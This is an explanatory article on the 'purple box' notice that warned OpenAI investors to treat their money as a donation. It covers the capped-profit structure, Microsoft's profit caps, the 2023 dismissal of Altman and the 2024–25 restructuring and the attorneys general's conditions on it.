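# OpenAI's warning to investors to treat their money as a donation

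## What the warning said and the company it described

OpenAI, the American developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a charity. In 2018 it added a for-profit arm, through which it could take money from investors as well as donors. The papers that investors and employees received began with a notice in a purple box. In it, OpenAI warned investors that they might lose everything, advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", and put the charity's mission ahead of profit. Some readers have since taken the notice as the record of a duty that bound the company, and others as a risk disclosure on an otherwise ordinary investment. Both readings depend on the exact wording and on the unusual kind of company it described.

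### The notice, clause by clause

The best-known version of the warning appears at the top of the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, which OpenAI formed in December 2022. An operating agreement is the contract among the members (the owners) of a limited liability company that sets their rights and the duties of whoever manages the business.

The notice opens with warnings between asterisks. An investment in the company is "high-risk", and investors "could lose their capital contribution", meaning all the money they put in, and see no return. Documents that offer securities routinely include such language. The next sentence is the donation warning, which says "it would be wise" to view any investment in the spirit of a donation. This is advice about how to regard the money and does not make it a gift. An investor who followed the advice still held a contractual interest in the company's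 profits.

OpenAI gave as its reason that it may be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, OpenAI means a highly advanced AI system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Nobody can say with confidence what a large sum of money would buy if machines did most of the work that people now do for pay, or whether having it would matter much. In *OpenAI LP*, the March 2019 post that announced the for-profit arm, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it hoped to work out how to create a return only after it had built safe AGI. Investors would therefore receive any return at a time when the value of money was in doubt.

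The mission-first clause, which follows the asterisks, sets out a duty rather than advice. Under it, the company exists to advance the mission of the OpenAI nonprofit, which is to see that safe AGI is developed and benefits everyone. The company's duty to that mission and the principles of the OpenAI Charter, which the nonprofit published in April 2018, "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in the interest of another person or purpose rather than one's own. The directors of an ordinary business owe such duties to the company and its shareholders, but this clause puts a charitable purpose first.

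According to the warning, the company "may never make a profit" and has no obligation to make one. It may also put "any or all" of its cash flow back into research, development and related expenses, with no obligation to the members. An investor could therefore get nothing back if the business failed, or if it earned a great deal and its managers spent it all on research, which would not breach the agreement.

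The notice ends by referring the reader to Section 6.4 for details. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of legal experts and a former OpenAI employee, noted in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the operating agreement, which contains that section, was not publicly available. The reference comes right after the sentence on reinvestment, so Section 6.4 probably elaborates on the company's freedom to withhold payouts, but this is a guess based on where the reference appears.

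### Why a charity wanted investors

OpenAI says it created the for-profit arm to pay for computing. OpenAI (2025) gave the fullest account in a court filing against Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the nonprofit's board in February 2018 and later sued. In 2017 the lab was training programs to play Dota, a competitive video game, and its researchers found that a general learning algorithm kept improving as they gave it more computing power, seemingly without limit. They concluded that computing power was a key to AGI and would cost billions of dollars a year. Three of the founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, estimated that developing AGI would cost $10 billion in total.

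Donations fell far short of the founders' $10 billion. The nonprofit's 2017 tax return, one of the court exhibits described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), shows revenue of about $33 million, mostly contributions and grants. At that rate, raising $10 billion would have taken about 300 years.

OpenAI's account of its own history deserves some caution because it is a litigant, but this part holds up well. OpenAI gave the same reason in its 2019 announcement, years before the lawsuit, when it wrote of investing billions in cloud computing, talented staff and AI supercomputers. Outside reporting from the time supports it. In *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, an article for Fortune, Kahn (2019) reported that computing for the Dota work alone had probably cost millions, and that Sutskever had earned more than $1.9 million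 in 2016. Rival laboratories inside large cloud companies also had an advantage because they did not pay market rates for server time. Kahn's article wrongly describes the nonprofit as having a $1 billion endowment. That figure was a pledge, and the tax returns for 2016 and 2017 together show revenue of roughly $46 million.

A charity cannot sell shares or pay dividends, so OpenAI needed a second entity to offer investors a return. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission, so it created a hybrid, which it called a "capped-profit" company.

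### How the capped-profit arm worked

The hybrid was a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, and limited partners have a financial interest in it but do not manage it. The nonprofit was OpenAI LP's general partner, and the investors and employees were its limited partners, so control and financial interest were largely separate. OpenAI said the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the Charter. Everyone who invested or worked there signed an agreement that this obligation came first, even at the expense of some or all of their stake.

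In the same announcement, OpenAI repeated a commitment from its Charter. It said it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values to avoid a competitive race that would make safety hard to prioritize, even if that meant reduced payouts or none for investors.

OpenAI also adopted two rules to protect the nonprofit's board from its own members' financial interests. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, including payouts to investors and employees. In March 2019 the board had eight members, three of them employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever). At most three of the eight could hold stakes, so at least five would have been free to vote on a payout.

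Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on OpenAI's board while his charitable foundation was one of the company's first investors. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement whether a foundation's holding counted as the director's own under the rules.

The last element was the profit cap, which limited an investor's total payout to a multiple of the sum invested. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each limited partner in advance, and for the first round it was 100 times the investment. Investors would receive their share of whatever the partnership distributed, up to that cap.

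Take an investor who put in $10 million, for whom the cap stands at $1 billion:

| Investor's share before the cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives the excess |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 (loses $10 million) | $0 |
| $4 million | $4 million (loses $6 million) | $0 |
| $600 million | $600 million | $0 |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |

The cap has no effect until the investment has grown a hundredfold, which very few investments do. Below that point, the investor's position resembles that of any early backer of a risky start-up. An investor might also rationally ignore the advice to think of the money as a donation. Someone who invested $10 million and saw a 1 percent chance of reaching the $1 billion cap, and total loss otherwise, would expect to get back $10 million, the same as the stake, leaving aside the years of waiting. Anyone more optimistic than that could treat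 the investment as a good bet.

OpenAI said the 100-times cap was in proportion to the risks and expected to set lower caps in later rounds. It also expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff, so most of the gain would go to the nonprofit. According to Kahn, investors in the first round included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation, while Microsoft invested separately in July 2019 under a cap that OpenAI would not disclose. The caps lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI replaced them with ordinary stock, according to its *Our structure*.

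OpenAI allowed for such changes from the start, writing in its 2019 announcement that the mission came first "even with respect to OpenAI LP's structure" and that it might update the arrangement as the world changed.

### Which versions carried the donation warning

The wording of the purple box varied from one document to another, though writers often quote it as if it were a single text. Only some versions include the donation warning.

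The earliest version of the warning in the trial record is from August 31, 2018, in a term sheet (a short summary of an investment's proposed terms) that Altman emailed to Musk. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*, a running log of the trial, puts the term sheet's length at about four pages. It opened with a purple box under the words "Important warning". In the text quoted by The Verge, OpenAI warned investors that the risk was high and that they could lose their whole contribution, advised them to view it in the spirit of a donation, and expressed doubt about money after AGI. The text matches the later OpenAI Global warning almost word for word, but the company it names is OpenAI LP, a partnership that did not yet legally exist when Musk received the pitch.

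The 2018 term sheet also said, though in the first person, that "our duty" to the mission comes before any obligation to make a profit, and that "we may never make" one. The Verge quotes this passage but does not say it was inside the box. The term sheet also states, more bluntly than anything in the OpenAI Global notice, that the fiduciary duties of the nonprofit's board "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners".

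In its March 2019 announcement, OpenAI wrote that its employee and investor papers "start with big purple boxes like this" and included a captioned picture of one. The caption explains two terms, "general partner" and "limited partners". In the 2018 wording, "Limited Partners" appears in the passages on reinvestment and fiduciary duty, while the donation warning contains neither term. The caption is therefore good evidence that the published box dealt with the mission and the partners' claims on profit. Not For Private Gain also describes the post as excerpting the agreement's passages on the primacy of the mission. Neither the announcement's text nor the caption mentions a donation, so the post is a sound source for the mission-first clause but not for the donation warning, even though that warning had appeared in the term sheet six months earlier.

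The agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), an investment vehicle tied to OpenAI Global, is dated April 10, 2023. Its cover has a notice headed "Important", with clauses that put the mission first, disclaim any duty to make a profit and allow reinvestment, along with the reference to Section 6.4. The notice omits the donation warning and the lines about high risk and lost contributions. Below it, the usual legends in capital letters state that no regulator has approved the interests and that holders may not freely resell them.

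The notice in the Aestas agreement may be shorter because the agreement's terms are for staff. Interests vest over four years, with a quarter vesting after the first, and the company may require a member to withdraw once neither the member nor the member's family affiliates work for OpenAI. People who receive units as part of their pay have less need of a warning about losing a capital contribution, although this explanation is an inference from the terms.

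Aestas members faced tight limits on turning their units into cash. They could not transfer or withdraw an interest without the company's consent, and a member who left had no right to have the interest bought back. Sales depended largely on tender offers that the manager organized or approved, and the manager also set the price. The reinvestment sentence covered the cash flow of OpenAI Global as well as that of Aestas, so money could stay in OpenAI Global and never reach Aestas, the vehicle in which the members held their units.

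| Document | Date | Donation warning | Mission-first clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term sheet for OpenAI LP | August 31, 2018 | Yes | Yes |
| Announcement of OpenAI LP | March 11, 2019 | No mention in text or caption | Yes |
| Agreement of Aestas, LLC | April 10, 2023 | No | Yes |
| Operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC | Company formed December 28, 2022 | Yes | Yes |

### The companies behind the documents

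OpenAI LP and OpenAI Global, LLC were separate entities, though accounts of OpenAI's history often say that the first became the second. According to OpenAI's court filing, the partnership was formed on September 19, 2018, nineteen days after the term sheet and almost six months before the public announcement. On January 23, 2023, OpenAI converted it into a limited liability company named OpenAI OpCo, LLC, whose employees the Aestas agreement refers to. OpenAI had formed OpenAI Global, LLC as a new company on December 28, 2022, while the partnership still existed under its old name.

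The nonprofit controlled OpenAI Global through a wholly owned company, OpenAI GP LLC, which managed OpenAI Global under the operating agreement, as Not For Private Gain explains from OpenAI's own description. OpenAI GP LLC also managed Aestas, and Altman signed on its behalf as chief executive.

OpenAI Global did not exist when Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation invested, or when Microsoft made its first investment in July 2019, so those investors cannot have originally signed the famous warning in its operating agreement. For the earliest backers, the closest surviving wording is in the 2018 term sheet, which summarized proposed terms and was not itself the partnership agreement.

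## Binding duty or risk notice: the two readings and how they fared to 2023

The purple box appeared at the top of long contracts, and a notice placed there has legal force only if the contract's terms put it into effect. People who read the notice as a binding duty think the terms did this. Others read it as a risk disclosure and point to the profits that Microsoft and other backers expected. Both sides have good evidence, partly because they rely on different sentences of the notice.

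### How a company can owe its first duty to a mission

OpenAI formed these companies under Delaware law, which gives partnerships and limited liability companies wide freedom to write their own rules. If the agreement is silent, whoever manages the business owes fiduciary duties to the company and its members. The agreement may expand, restrict or eliminate those duties, but it may not eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a minimum obligation not to cheat the other side of what it bargained for. The members of an LLC can therefore validly agree that its managers will serve a charity's mission and owe the members little beyond what the contract promises. An ordinary Delaware corporation has much less freedom because it cannot release its directors from their basic duty of loyalty.

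OpenAI seems to have used this freedom. According to Not For Private Gain, the operating agreement changed the default duties to put advancing the charitable mission above all else. The group called this a legally enforceable obligation.

OpenAI also had a strong tax reason to make the duty binding. When a charity joins a partnership, or an LLC taxed as one, US tax law treats the venture's activities as the charity's own, so the charity can lose its tax exemption if the venture is run for its investors. The leading guidance is *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998), a published IRS interpretation of tax law that compares two hypothetical hospitals. In both cases, a charity puts its hospital into an LLC with a for-profit company that wants a reasonable return.

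The first charity keeps its exemption. It appoints three of the five board members, and the LLC's governing documents state that the board's duty to serve the community "overrides" any duty to operate for the owners' financial benefit. Those terms are enforceable under state law. The second charity loses its exemption. It shares control of the board equally with the investor, a subsidiary of the investor runs the hospital day to day, and the top two executives used to work for the investor. The IRS also cites the lack of any "binding obligation" in the documents to serve charitable purposes.

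The mission-first clause closely resembles the language that saved the first hospital. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, quotes an even closer match from the partnership agreement of an OpenAI subsidiary, which required the business to give "priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits" for its other participants. The IRS had approved of documents that gave charitable purposes "priority over maximizing profits" for the owners. OpenAI's lawyers very probably had the tax rule in mind when they drafted this language. If so, the clause cannot have been merely symbolic, because the OpenAI nonprofit's exemption depended partly on its being binding.

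Deleting only the donation warning would have changed neither the managers' duties nor any investor's share of the profits. If OpenAI had instead removed the mission-first clause and the terms that carried it out, the ordinary duties to members would have come back. The warning has a more modest legal use, since an investor who signed below it would struggle to claim later that nobody had mentioned the risk.

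Three specialists in nonprofit law, Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, argue for taking the structure seriously in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024). They quote the donation warning but base their argument on the nonprofit's control of the companies below it and on the agreement, signed by outside investors and employees, to operate the partnership for charitable purposes. They add that "even the most carefully thought-out structures are for naught" unless the nonprofit's directors carry out their fiduciary duties.

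In a November 2024 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Chan Loui listed other protections that OpenAI had built in. One was that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. An investor that cared only about money would be reluctant to accept this limit, so the term is some evidence that the mission took priority in the deal itself and not only on the cover page.

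The weak point in the binding reading is that hardly anyone could enforce the duty, even if it was binding. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that usually only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce its directors' duties. The investors had no reason to want stricter enforcement, and the public, which the mission was meant to benefit, had no standing to demand it. Chan Loui also doubted that the IRS had lost much revenue through the arrangement, since OpenAI had probably made no profits to tax.

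### What Microsoft bought

The case for the second reading begins with Microsoft, the largest investor. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and other backers were unwilling to donate billions to charity and wanted an investment that could earn a return. The details of that return stayed private for years, until they emerged in a filing by Elon Musk's lawyers. Heath (2026) quotes the filing at length in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*.

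| Year | Microsoft's investment | Profit cap | Most Microsoft could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | 6 times | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | 6 times, rising 20% a year | $60 billion at first |
| Total | $13 billion | About 7 times | $92 billion at first |

A Microsoft document supports the figures given by Musk's lawyers. At the 2026 trial, Musk's attorney went through a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board with Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive. The memo projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion, according to GeekWire, a technology news site. The $92 billion is exactly the sum of the three caps.

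Some commentators give a much higher cap, though the court record is the better source. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that Microsoft's limit was 100 times its investment, and calculated that $10 billion could therefore return up to $1 trillion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also lists Microsoft among investors with caps of up to 100 times. The figure probably comes from OpenAI's 2019 announcement, where it applied to the first round of investors. Microsoft had asked OpenAI to leave Microsoft's multiple out of the public announcement of their deal, so outsiders had little other information.

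With a 20 percent annual rise, the cap on the 2023 investment would grow from $60 billion to $149 billion after five increases, or from 6 times the investment to about 15 times. Accounts differ on what the increase applied to. In the filing, it applies to the 2023 investment. California Insider, reporting on the board memo, applies it to the whole $92 billion from 2025 until Microsoft had received its target, which would bring the total to more than $228 billion after five increases.

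A cap that grows this fast can rise faster than the company pays toward it. The first increase on $60 billion is $12 billion, while OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion. Unless OpenAI paid Microsoft very large sums early on, the amount left to pay before the excess began to go to the nonprofit would have kept growing.

The nonprofit would also have received little in the meantime. According to the filing quoted by Heath, Microsoft would get 49 percent of profits and the nonprofit 2 percent until outside investors had received their returns, which would total $261 billion. If the other 98 percent had all gone to those investors, the nonprofit would have collected only about $5 billion by then.

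Microsoft's executives did not regard the cap as a sacrifice. On July 14, 2019, finance chief Amy Hood wrote to Nadella and other executives that it was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". In the same email, which GeekWire found among more than 200 court documents, Hood noted that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money for Microsoft would come from Azure, its cloud computing business. OpenAI would spend heavily on Azure, and Microsoft's income from that spending was not capped.

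Altman did not treat Microsoft as a donor either. In February 2021, while the two companies were negotiating the second investment, he wrote to Microsoft's team that his preference was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". This fits poorly with the spirit of a donation, though it does not breach the mission-first clause, since a company can put its mission first and still hope to enrich its backers. It suggests that at least one of the people who gave the donation advice did not expect Microsoft to follow it.

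### A high ceiling and a high chance of nothing

Defenders of the notice can reply that an investment may offer a large possible return and still carry a large chance of losing everything. Nadella made this argument on the witness stand. California Insider reported that when Musk's attorney Steven Molo wrote up the $92 billion figure and remarked "Not bad", Nadella answered that Molo should write "92" or "zero" or "negative".

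Investing in OpenAI was a real risk in 2019, when it had no commercially significant product. According to documents reviewed by GeekWire, Microsoft's head of AI research, Harry Shum, had visited the lab and seen no immediate breakthrough toward AGI, and Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to develop the technology itself. On an all-or-nothing bet, an investor whose return is capped at 20 times the investment breaks even if the chance of success is 5 percent. With a cap of 6 times, the chance has to be about 17 percent. The lower caps in 2021 and 2023 are what one would expect if both sides thought OpenAI had become a safer investment.

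This reply defends the accuracy of the risk warning well, but it gives less support to the idea of a donation. Venture capitalists routinely price a risk and demand a multiple of their money to match it, which donors do not do. Microsoft also risked less than the notice implied, because even if it had lost its entire stake in OpenAI, it would still have had cloud revenue and a license to the technology.

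The two readings therefore conflict less than they seem to. The donation warning was a fair description of the odds in 2019, while the mission-first clause required the managers to put the mission ahead of profit if the two conflicted. An investor can invest entirely for profit under an agreement that ranks profit second. The separate question of whether that ranking would hold arose in November 2023.

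### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who made the decision, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, did not consult Microsoft. Mira Murati, the board's choice as interim chief executive, called Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

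Investors had very little legal recourse. They had no voting rights over management decisions, as Fortune noted, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. Under the 2018 term sheet, the directors owed fiduciary duties only to the nonprofit, and investors in OpenAI Global had accepted in writing that the company might never make a profit. A lawsuit over the board destroying the value of their stakes would have conflicted with both terms. Investors could have claimed only that someone had broken a specific promise in the contract or had acted in bad faith.

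Microsoft did have one substantial legal power, which was to block "Major Decisions" on its own. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, described by GeekWire, these included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Such decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent.

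This is less of a contradiction than it might seem. In the IRS's first hospital, the investor also had to consent to any change in the governing documents, and the charity kept its exemption. Microsoft had more say over distributions than that investor did, because the charity's appointees could outvote the investor's board members. But Microsoft's veto could block a payout, not force one, and GeekWire's list of decisions requiring its approval does not include dismissing a chief executive. The approval rights gave Microsoft no way to reverse what the board did in November 2023.

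Microsoft had other means. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to take in Altman and his colleagues, and on Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire them. The company estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, mostly to match the equity they would give up. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned.

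The employees were loyal, but they also had money at stake. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, pointed out in a letter to California's attorney general that the dismissal had jeopardized a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz remark in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that the staff's protest letter might have meant more if its signatories had not stood to profit. Still, money does not explain everyone's conduct. Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested equity when he backed the dismissal, and he said in a deposition quoted by Heath that he changed his mind because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed".

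Altman was back by Tuesday night, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. He had earlier discussed possible new directors with Microsoft by text message. Nadella testified in 2026 that he had objected to Diane Greene, formerly of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, formerly on Amazon's board, because of their ties to competitors, and neither joined. GeekWire calls this "something closer to a shadow veto", which overstates it a little. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought the economist Larry Summers "too risky", but Summers joined. The outgoing board formally appointed the new one, and GeekWire reported Nadella's testimony that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them.

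### Did investor influence show that the structure had failed?

Some people who quoted the purple box during the crisis argued that the structure had failed if investors could influence OpenAI's leadership at all. The financial columnist Matt Levine wrote, in a remark that Public Citizen cites, that Microsoft could tell OpenAI's board what to do "even without having a board seat".

The argument is too demanding as a test of the contract. The board had the power to dismiss Altman and used it without asking any investor. No court or shareholder vote reversed the decision, which is how the structure was supposed to work. The directors gave way because they faced losing nearly the entire staff, which the purple box did not address. The mission-first clause bound whoever managed the company. Employees had signed papers that put the mission ahead of their stakes, but they were still free to resign,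 and Microsoft was free to offer them jobs.

OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing power added to the imbalance. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. The board knew this without Microsoft having to threaten it. The chapter uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who are indispensable to a company and also hold large claims on its future profits. On this account, OpenAI guarded against pressure from ordinary shareholders, who were never much of a threat, and then gave profit interests to the employees and suppliers it most needed to keep.

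It is also unclear whether bringing Altman back betrayed the mission. A director who owed a duty only to the mission could have voted for his return in good conscience, believing that OpenAI would otherwise collapse into a division of Microsoft. Toner also appealed to the mission in defending the original dismissal, which she treated as a matter of the board's ability to supervise the company. Directors who agreed that the clause put the mission first could still disagree about which decision served it.

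The stronger version of the criticism is about control in practice, which tax law can take into account. The IRS's 1998 ruling cites a case from Hawaii in which several for-profit companies had no structural control over a nonprofit but directed it through contracts. The Tax Court held that they could use it as an "instrument" for their own ends, and that it did not qualify for exemption. Microsoft's position in 2023 was different in important ways, since OpenAI's board had just defied it, at least briefly. But under that reasoning, Microsoft's lack of a board seat would not have settled the matter if a regulator had found that private interests were running the charity.

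Public Citizen asked for an investigation of that kind in January 2024. In its letter, the group quoted the mission-first clause and noted that investors "are literally warned" to treat their money as a donation. It urged the attorney general to examine whether the for-profit business now controlled the nonprofit and, if so, to seek the nonprofit's dissolution and the transfer of its assets to other charities. By then Microsoft had gained a non-voting observer's seat, though OpenAI had not made clear on which board.

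## What happened to the promise in the 2024–25 restructuring

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn the capped-profit company described in the purple box into a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the corporation affects. The PBC would "run and control" OpenAI's business. The OpenAI nonprofit would own shares in the PBC but have no more say over it than any other minority shareholder, and would pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

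In a court filing that Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted in an open letter that April, OpenAI wrote that its latest investors had insisted on protection in case it failed to simplify its capital structure. If it failed, they would be released from certain funding commitments or could take their money back with interest, which a donor could not normally do.

The plan also depended on the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. Delaware had authority over the OpenAI nonprofit because it is incorporated there, and California because it holds assets there. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. The April letter asked both officials to halt the plan. Its signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and ten former OpenAI employees.

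On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The business would still become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and drop its profit caps, which OpenAI now said had suited a world with one dominant AGI project but not one with many. On October 28, 2025, while Musk was still fighting the restructuring in court, OpenAI announced that it had completed the recapitalization, which replaced capped interests in the business with ordinary shares in OpenAI Group PBC.

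### What investors held afterwards

After the restructuring, investors who had signed documents with the purple-box warning no longer had a cap on their returns. OpenAI says all shareholders now own the same type of stock and share proportionally in any growth.

| Holder | Stake at closing | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) | 26%, plus a warrant | $130 billion |
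| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

Microsoft's shares were already worth more on paper than the original $92 billion cap on its payouts. Microsoft also gained technology rights, because the restructuring ended the exclusion of AGI from its license, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

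The warrant is a contractual right for the nonprofit to acquire more shares at a set price. It pays off only if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6 percent a year. The higher the price is at that date, the more equity the nonprofit receives. For example, suppose a warrant covers 300 shares at $10 each and the holder takes the gain in shares. At a price of $15 the gain is $1,500, or 100 shares, and at $30 it is $6,000, or 200 shares. The real number of shares is secret. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, noted that investors therefore could not model how much the warrant would dilute their stakes.

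### The critics' case

Critics objected first to the change in the directors' duties. In its May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain argued that the mission would lose the priority the operating agreement gave it, because directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) are by default required only to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. The group called the PBC duty "toothless in practice". Only significant shareholders can sue to enforce it, and there was no reported case of any doing so.

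Keeping the nonprofit in control would not fully solve this problem. A director appointed by the nonprofit has the same balancing duty as one chosen by investors. If that duty seemed to require putting profit first, the nonprofit could replace the director, but the new one would be bound by the same law. The nonprofit would also stop managing the business and instead elect the people who oversee it. The attorneys general would lose some of their power over the company, because they exercise it through the nonprofit's board.

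Critics also objected that investors who had accepted in writing that they might get nothing would now receive gains that the caps had reserved for the nonprofit. In the April letter, Not For Private Gain warned of a possible "massive reallocation of wealth" from humanity to shareholders. The group cared even more about the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, which it thought no sum could replace. It compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

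The purple box played a limited part in these arguments. In the May letter, the group quoted the mission-first clause in full as the source of the company's legal duty, but left out the donation warning. The April letter relied mainly on the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, the Charter, Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress and the 2019 announcement that all investors signed agreements putting the Charter first. One critic, the journalist Garrison Lovely, did use the donation warning's reasoning. He quoted the line about money in a post-AGI world to argue that OpenAI itself had encouraged people to imagine almost limitless profits, and so could hardly dismiss the value of the share above the caps as fantasy.

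### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI also quoted the purple box, three days after the group's May letter. Its lawyers' *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), addressed to California's attorney general, answered a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. The response cited the mission-first clause and the sentence on reinvestment to show that investors had been "clearly notified" of the terms. It too left out the donation warning.

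The lawyers mainly argued that OpenAI needed capital. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. By 2025 Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in a year and Google $75 billion, while Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion. The lawyers wrote that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer ordinary equity, and that those who did invest had made near-term changes a condition of their investment. They argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI instead.

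OpenAI also denied that the nonprofit was giving anything up. The nonprofit would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time and for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. As a large shareholder, it would have money to spend on its mission as the company grew. The lawyers conceded that PBC directors must balance three interests, and did not promise that the directors' primary duty would be to the mission, as the critics wanted.

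The need to raise capital explains why OpenAI offered new investors uncapped shares better than it explains why it lifted the caps on old investors, who had already handed over their money. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pressed this point in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. OpenAI could have sold uncapped stock from then on and left the earlier bargains alone. One likely reason it did not is that the 2019 terms let Microsoft veto changes to the company's structure, and Microsoft had little reason to approve a change that kept its own returns capped while other investors' returns were uncapped. Lifting the caps would then be an understandable concession in a negotiation, though still a cost to the nonprofit.

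### Did the nonprofit lose money?

Whether the exchange was bad depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. The columnist Matt Levine estimated that investors could have collected about $272 billion before reaching their caps, and Musk's lawyers gave a similar figure of $261 billion. For simplicity, the table assigns the first $272 billion to holders of capped interests and the rest to the nonprofit.

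| Total eventually paid out | Nonprofit under the caps | Nonprofit with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |

If OpenAI is worth less than about $368 billion, the nonprofit does better with shares than it would have under the old arrangement. Above that value it does worse, and the gap widens quickly until the warrant begins to pay. The old arrangement would have given the nonprofit nearly everything if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, but very little otherwise.

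Some critics based their case on that extreme outcome. Lovely used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI might be worth to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, of which Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent under the caps. Mowshowitz, who also criticized the deal, called that calculation "deeply silly". He put the loss at more than $250 billion and thought a case could be made for $500 billion. He also corrected his initial assumption that OpenAI's $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's share.

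The nonprofit probably lost money in the restructuring, even without a forecast of trillions of dollars. If the whole business was worth $500 billion and the capped claims on it could never pay more than $272 billion, the nonprofit's remainder was worth at least $228 billion. The nonprofit received shares worth $130 billion and a warrant of unknown value. The difference could be smaller because Microsoft's latest cap rose by 20 percent a year and OpenAI had taken in more investors since Levine made his estimate. Buyers may also have agreed to the $500 billion price only because they expected the caps to be removed.

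The nonprofit did gain some things the table omits. It can now sell its shares or borrow against them, whereas profits above the caps might have taken decades to arrive or never come. It pledged $25 billion to health and to protection against AI risks, though it planned to spend only about $1 billion in the first year. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), far more than the roughly $30 billion that newspapers reported under the original plan.

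Based on the public figures, the nonprofit probably gave up value, perhaps a great deal. OpenAI's own lawyers had listed the nonprofit's "residual" stake, its claim on what remained after the caps, among its charitable assets, so its value mattered. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers counseled the board, which approved the terms unanimously, but it has not published the caps or the warrant's terms. Neither state put a figure on the stake, though Delaware hired its own financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis. California relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially "fair or reasonable" to the nonprofit in accepting it.

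### What the attorneys general required

California and Delaware obtained more concessions on governance than on money. The California Attorney General (2025) set out California's terms in a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit dated October 27, 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes Delaware's terms, which are largely the same.

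The central condition is that the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, the public document that creates the corporation. A safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but may not serve as a PBC director.

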